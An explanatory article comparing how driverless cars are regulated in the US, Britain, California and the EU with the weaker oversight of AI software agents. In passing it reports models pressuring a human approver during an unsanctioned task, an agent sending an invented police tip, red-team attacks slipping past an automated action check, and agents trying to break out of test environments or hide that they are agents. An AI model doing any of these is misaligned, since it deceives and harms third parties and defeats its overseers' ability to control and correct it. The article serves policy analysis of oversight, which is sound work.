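Approval also works only as well as the software that decides which actions need it. A payment is easy to recognise, but the tip was a few sentences in a text box, and a filter looking for purchases and deletions would have missed it. The person approving also depends on the agent to report honestly what it is doing. In tests the British institute ran with safeguards lowered, models from Anthropic and OpenAI pressured a human approver while carrying out an unsanctioned task, according to KRDO.

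Anthropic favours a third arrangement, in which automated checks handle individual actions and people monitor the work and step in. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this user falls between an approver and an observer. The company argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. For routine programming, the evidence supports this. The software's 89 per cent is so far above the testers' 13.6 per cent that real programmers could be several times as attentive as the testers and still do worse than the software.

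Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on several plans, but the published results all come from Claude Code. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks devising attacks on the check, which still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. A shared check also has the same weakness as shared driving software, since a command that gets past it for one user may get past it for all of them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so its position is closer to Gan's than the argument over approval prompts suggests. They still disagree about how many actions people should review.

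Somebody also has to be there to step in. The programmers in the February study were mostly at their screens, but an always-on assistant may act at 3 am. An alert on a sleeping owner's phone doesn't help if the agent keeps working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a better arrangement for its own test environments. When a classifier detects a model trying to break out, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can respond in the morning because the agent has already stopped.

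## Who must answer for a machine that acts on its own

When a driver runs a red light and injures someone, the police can fine the driver, the driver's insurer pays, and a court can take away the driver's license. None of this works when a car drives itself, so legislators have begun to assign the driver's responsibilities to companies. There are far fewer rules specifically for software agents that send messages and spend money.

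### Crash reports in the United States

The first national US rule of this kind was a crash-reporting order. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The order covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as driverless systems. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) moved the reports to a web form that August without changing what companies had to report. An April 2023 amendment added a five-day report, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

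The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road. The company has five days to report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For systems at Level 3 and above, the company must also report within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and must include most lesser crashes in a monthly report.

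The 30-second window means a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the software switched off shortly before impact. Tesla uses a five-second window in its own safety figures. The five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, so a report 30 days late could cost about $836,000.

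The order's largest gap is near misses. A crash requires a physical impact, so the order did not cover Waymo's cars when they passed school buses or drove into closed lanes without hitting anything. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would mean more work for companies. The agency noted that it also learns of problems from complaints and the press, and that manufacturers must report safety defects separately.

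NHTSA estimates that companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, about the work of ten full-time employees. The agency could ask them to report more, although near misses are harder to define than crashes and far more numerous. A rule covering only vehicles that enter closed roads or illegally pass school buses would avoid most of that difficulty.

The order also gives the public an incomplete picture, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the revised order did little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026 and plans to make it a permanent regulation. Otherwise it expires in April 2028.

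### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

US manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must first authorise a self-driving vehicle. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) quotes the required level of safety as at least that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, so Waymo's comparison with average drivers would not by itself prove that its cars meet the British standard.

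Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, whose name appears on a public register. The "user-in-charge" is the person seated where they could take control while the car drives itself. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that this person can claim immunity for offences arising from the way the car drives, and that the entity is primarily responsible. The user loses this immunity if the car signals them to take over and they fail to respond in time.

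If a car travels with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes the operator's general duty as detecting and responding to problems.

Only parts of the Act are in use. Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Limits on marketing driver assistance as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The main authorisation scheme needs further regulations, and the government finished consulting on them in March 2026. It has aimed to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

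### California's permits and notices

California also requires permission in advance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the state's latest rules, which the agency adopted on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe.

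The required 50,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two hours, are enough to expose a very bad system but too few to show that a system is good. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would average 0.2 over that distance, so a company could easily have none by luck. The safety case therefore matters much more than the mileage.

A permit limits the cars to the roads and conditions that the company has declared, and the DMV can tighten those limits by restricting the number of cars, their speed, where they go and the weather they drive in. In November 2026, it used this kind of power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. Waymo's city service continued, whereas in 2023 the DMV had stopped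 Cruise's driverless cars altogether.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice states the alleged violation and when it happened, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777*, a summary of the law that created it. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours and may contest it. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) adds that a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

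Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine, and WheelFront reports that critics had wanted more. But a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company of Waymo's size, while losing the right to drive on certain roads would. The notices will therefore matter if the DMV uses them to decide when to restrict a permit.

To keep cars from getting in the way at emergencies, the same law lets officials send a company a message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay away.

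### What Congress, China and the United Nations are doing

No federal law specifically covers driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act would set safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel approved the bill 12 to 11, after Democrat Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship. Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove the power that California used against Waymo.

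A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would create the first federal framework for driverless lorries that cross state lines. It passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but was still not law in mid-November. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, but the committee's likely next chair, Rick Larsen, has said he won't start from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). Campaigners want him to start again, partly because they think the bill would let untested vehicles on to the roads too quickly.

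NHTSA is working on the first federal standards for how automated cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants them finished before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison said manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That certainty requires fixed tests, but a car could pass a test with one arrangement of cones and still drive into a closure that looks different. Regulators would still need crash reports and the power to restrict a fleet.

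China has relied on city rules and national pilot schemes. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, hold the owner or manager of a fully driverless car responsible for traffic violations and for compensating victims. The owner can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. National ministries started a pilot scheme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in November 2023 and approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025.

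United Nations Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets requirements for Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. A UN working party has also drafted a global regulation for automated driving in general. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the American public to comment on the draft. Countries that vote for such a regulation agree to begin their own process for adopting it, so it would not bind any driver or company directly.

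### If a driverless taxi runs a red light

Suppose a driverless taxi in San Francisco runs a red light on a Monday and hits a cyclist, who goes to hospital. The company learns of the crash the same day.

A police officer who saw the violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must send it to the DMV by Thursday. The law refers to officers "observing" a violation, so it is less clear what an officer who arrives afterwards can do. The company's report to NHTSA is due on Saturday, because five-day reports get no extension for weekends. If the company later learns that the injuries were worse than it thought, it must update that report by the 15th of the following month. The DMV also requires collision reports.

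California has no special compensation scheme for such crashes. The cyclist would have to claim against the company by arguing that it was careless or the car was defective. The car's video would probably be the best evidence. The company must have $5 million available through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Under a state law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

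The DMV could restrict or suspend the company's permit, which would affect its whole California fleet. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless passenger services, could also stop the rides. NHTSA could require a recall covering cars in every state.

If the crash happened in London after the whole Automated Vehicles Act had come into force, the passenger would not be a driver and would face no driving charge. The regulator could fine the self-driving entity and the operator or order them to fix the problem. The government could suspend the vehicle's authorisation or the operator's licence.

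A cyclist hit by a self-driving car would have an easier claim in Britain than in California. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by an automated vehicle driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The cyclist would have to show that the car caused the crash, but not that its software was defective. Compensation could fall if the cyclist was partly to blame.

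Further regulations will determine exactly what the British companies must report and when. The Act itself makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false safety information, with heavier penalties in some cases where someone dies or is seriously injured. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash shows why regulators need such a rule.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

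The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit duty of human oversight for software. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely. The company must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

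Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is for. The category includes certain AI used in employment, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices. Cars are largely outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules. Article 14 would not normally cover an always-on assistant that orders its owner's dinner, even if it acts without asking, but it probably would if an employer used the assistant to rank job applicants.

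Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to the National Law Review. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a person who watches and can step in may be enough. But people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and in Anthropic's experiment they approved most of the dangerous commands. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a company for evidence that its overseers catch mistakes.

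### False reports and unwanted purchases under US law

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for agents in general. Someone harmed by an agent has to rely on laws written for people, companies and simpler software.

Suppose an agent sends the police an invented tip while its owner is asleep, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did during Anthropic's test. Laws against false reports generally apply only to someone who knew the report was false, and the owner knew nothing about it. The law also does not treat software as a person who can commit a crime. A prosecutor would have a better case if the owner had asked for the false tip.

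Someone wrongly accused in the tip could sue the owner or the developer for defamation or negligence. They would normally have to show at least that the defendant had been careless, and courts have rarely had to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that works overnight. California bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, which would help the victim, but they would still have to prove the rest of the case.

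The law on purchases is clearer but less favourable to the owner. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no person reviewed the deal. The definition was meant for programs such as automatic ordering systems, but it also fits a modern assistant. If an owner lets an agent shop and it orders 20 kettles instead of two, the seller can argue that the order is binding.

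The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing the wrong number into a shop's website. It does not clearly cover an error by the buyer's own agent. Federal law limits what people owe for unauthorised card payments, usually to $50 on a credit card, but a bank might argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent the card. For most people, the shop's returns policy would be the quickest remedy.

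The owner might also claim against the company that supplied the agent, though the company's terms of service may limit what it has to pay. A clear record of the owner's instructions would help settle who made the mistake. If the owner set a limit of $100 and the agent spent $600, the owner has a much stronger case than if they had only told the agent to "buy what we need".

### Cars and agents compared

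| | Driverless cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before deployment | California requires a permit; Britain will require authorisation; the US government requires neither | None for most agents; the EU will require checks on high-risk systems, many of them by the company itself |
| Limits on where the system may operate | The permit or authorisation sets roads and conditions | Developers, owners and employers choose the tools and data |
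| Incident reporting | Serious US crashes within five days | No general duty; some rules for the gravest incidents and, later, for high-risk systems in the EU |
| Named responsible party | The permit holder in California; the self-driving entity in Britain | No general rule; the EU gives duties to suppliers and users of high-risk systems |
| Power to suspend | California's DMV can restrict or stop a fleet; Britain's government will be able to | No US regulator has a general power; EU authorities will be able to withdraw unsafe high-risk systems |

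California requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law focuses on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, so a false tip that a spam filter blocked would probably not qualify.

### Should agents have rules like those for cars?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose adapting the levels of driving automation to AI agents. They argue that without such a scale, regulators risk applying the same standard to very different systems. A program that follows fixed steps may need little oversight, while one that chooses its own steps may need much more testing and monitoring.

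Thousands of copies of an agent run the same model, so one fault can appear in all of them, as it did in Waymo's cars. Each owner may notice a single odd event and put it down to bad luck, but a regulator that received every report could recognise the pattern. A named company would then have to correct the fault, and a regulator with the power to suspend the agents could limit the damage in the meantime.

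A reporting rule that starts at discovery cannot shorten the time a mistake goes unnoticed. If Anthropic had been under a five-day rule that started when it found the Philadelphia tip, it would have had to report by 3 October 2026 instead of telling the police on 7 October. But 72 days had already passed before anyone at the company noticed. People usually notice a car crash at once, while an agent's mistake can stay hidden in a log.

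Driverless-car permits would be much harder to transfer to AI agents. A driverless car has one job, and its operational design domain describes where it can do that job. OpenAI's Dots can work across thousands of apps, and an agent that handles calendars well may be poor at managing payments. A permit based on tests of one task would be little guide to how well the agent does the other, and the developer may add new tools the week after the tests.

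Regulators could instead set limits on actions. An agent might be free to read and summarise but need testing before it could move money or file reports with public bodies. Its permissions would then be its operating domain. This would work for payments, which software can easily identify, but less well for text boxes on websites, where an agent can use the same tool to post a restaurant review or accuse someone of murder.

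Agents also lack an agreed unit of exposure, like the miles regulators can use to calculate crash rates for cars. Suppose one agent takes 10 tool calls to finish a job and another takes 200, and each causes harm once in every 1,000 jobs. They are equally safe per job, but the first causes harm once in every 10,000 calls and the second once in every 200,000. Measured by tool call, the second appears 20 times safer only because it uses more calls for each job.

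Miles are an imperfect unit too, so researchers compare driving on similar roads. For agents, they could count harmful mistakes per 1,000 payments or messages sent. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a mistake and publish how many actions their agents take. The lack of a unit justifies caution about setting a maximum error rate, but it is not a strong reason to reject incident reports. NHTSA's order does not depend on mileage, and a single report can be enough to start an investigation.

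Agents that people run on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, are the hardest to fit into the car model because a regulator has no fleet to suspend. Rules could still apply to the services these agents use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention proposals for agents to identify and authenticate themselves. If agents did so, a bank could require the owner's confirmation before an agent's first payment, and a police website could hold an automated tip until a person confirmed it. An agent that hid that it was an agent would avoid both checks.
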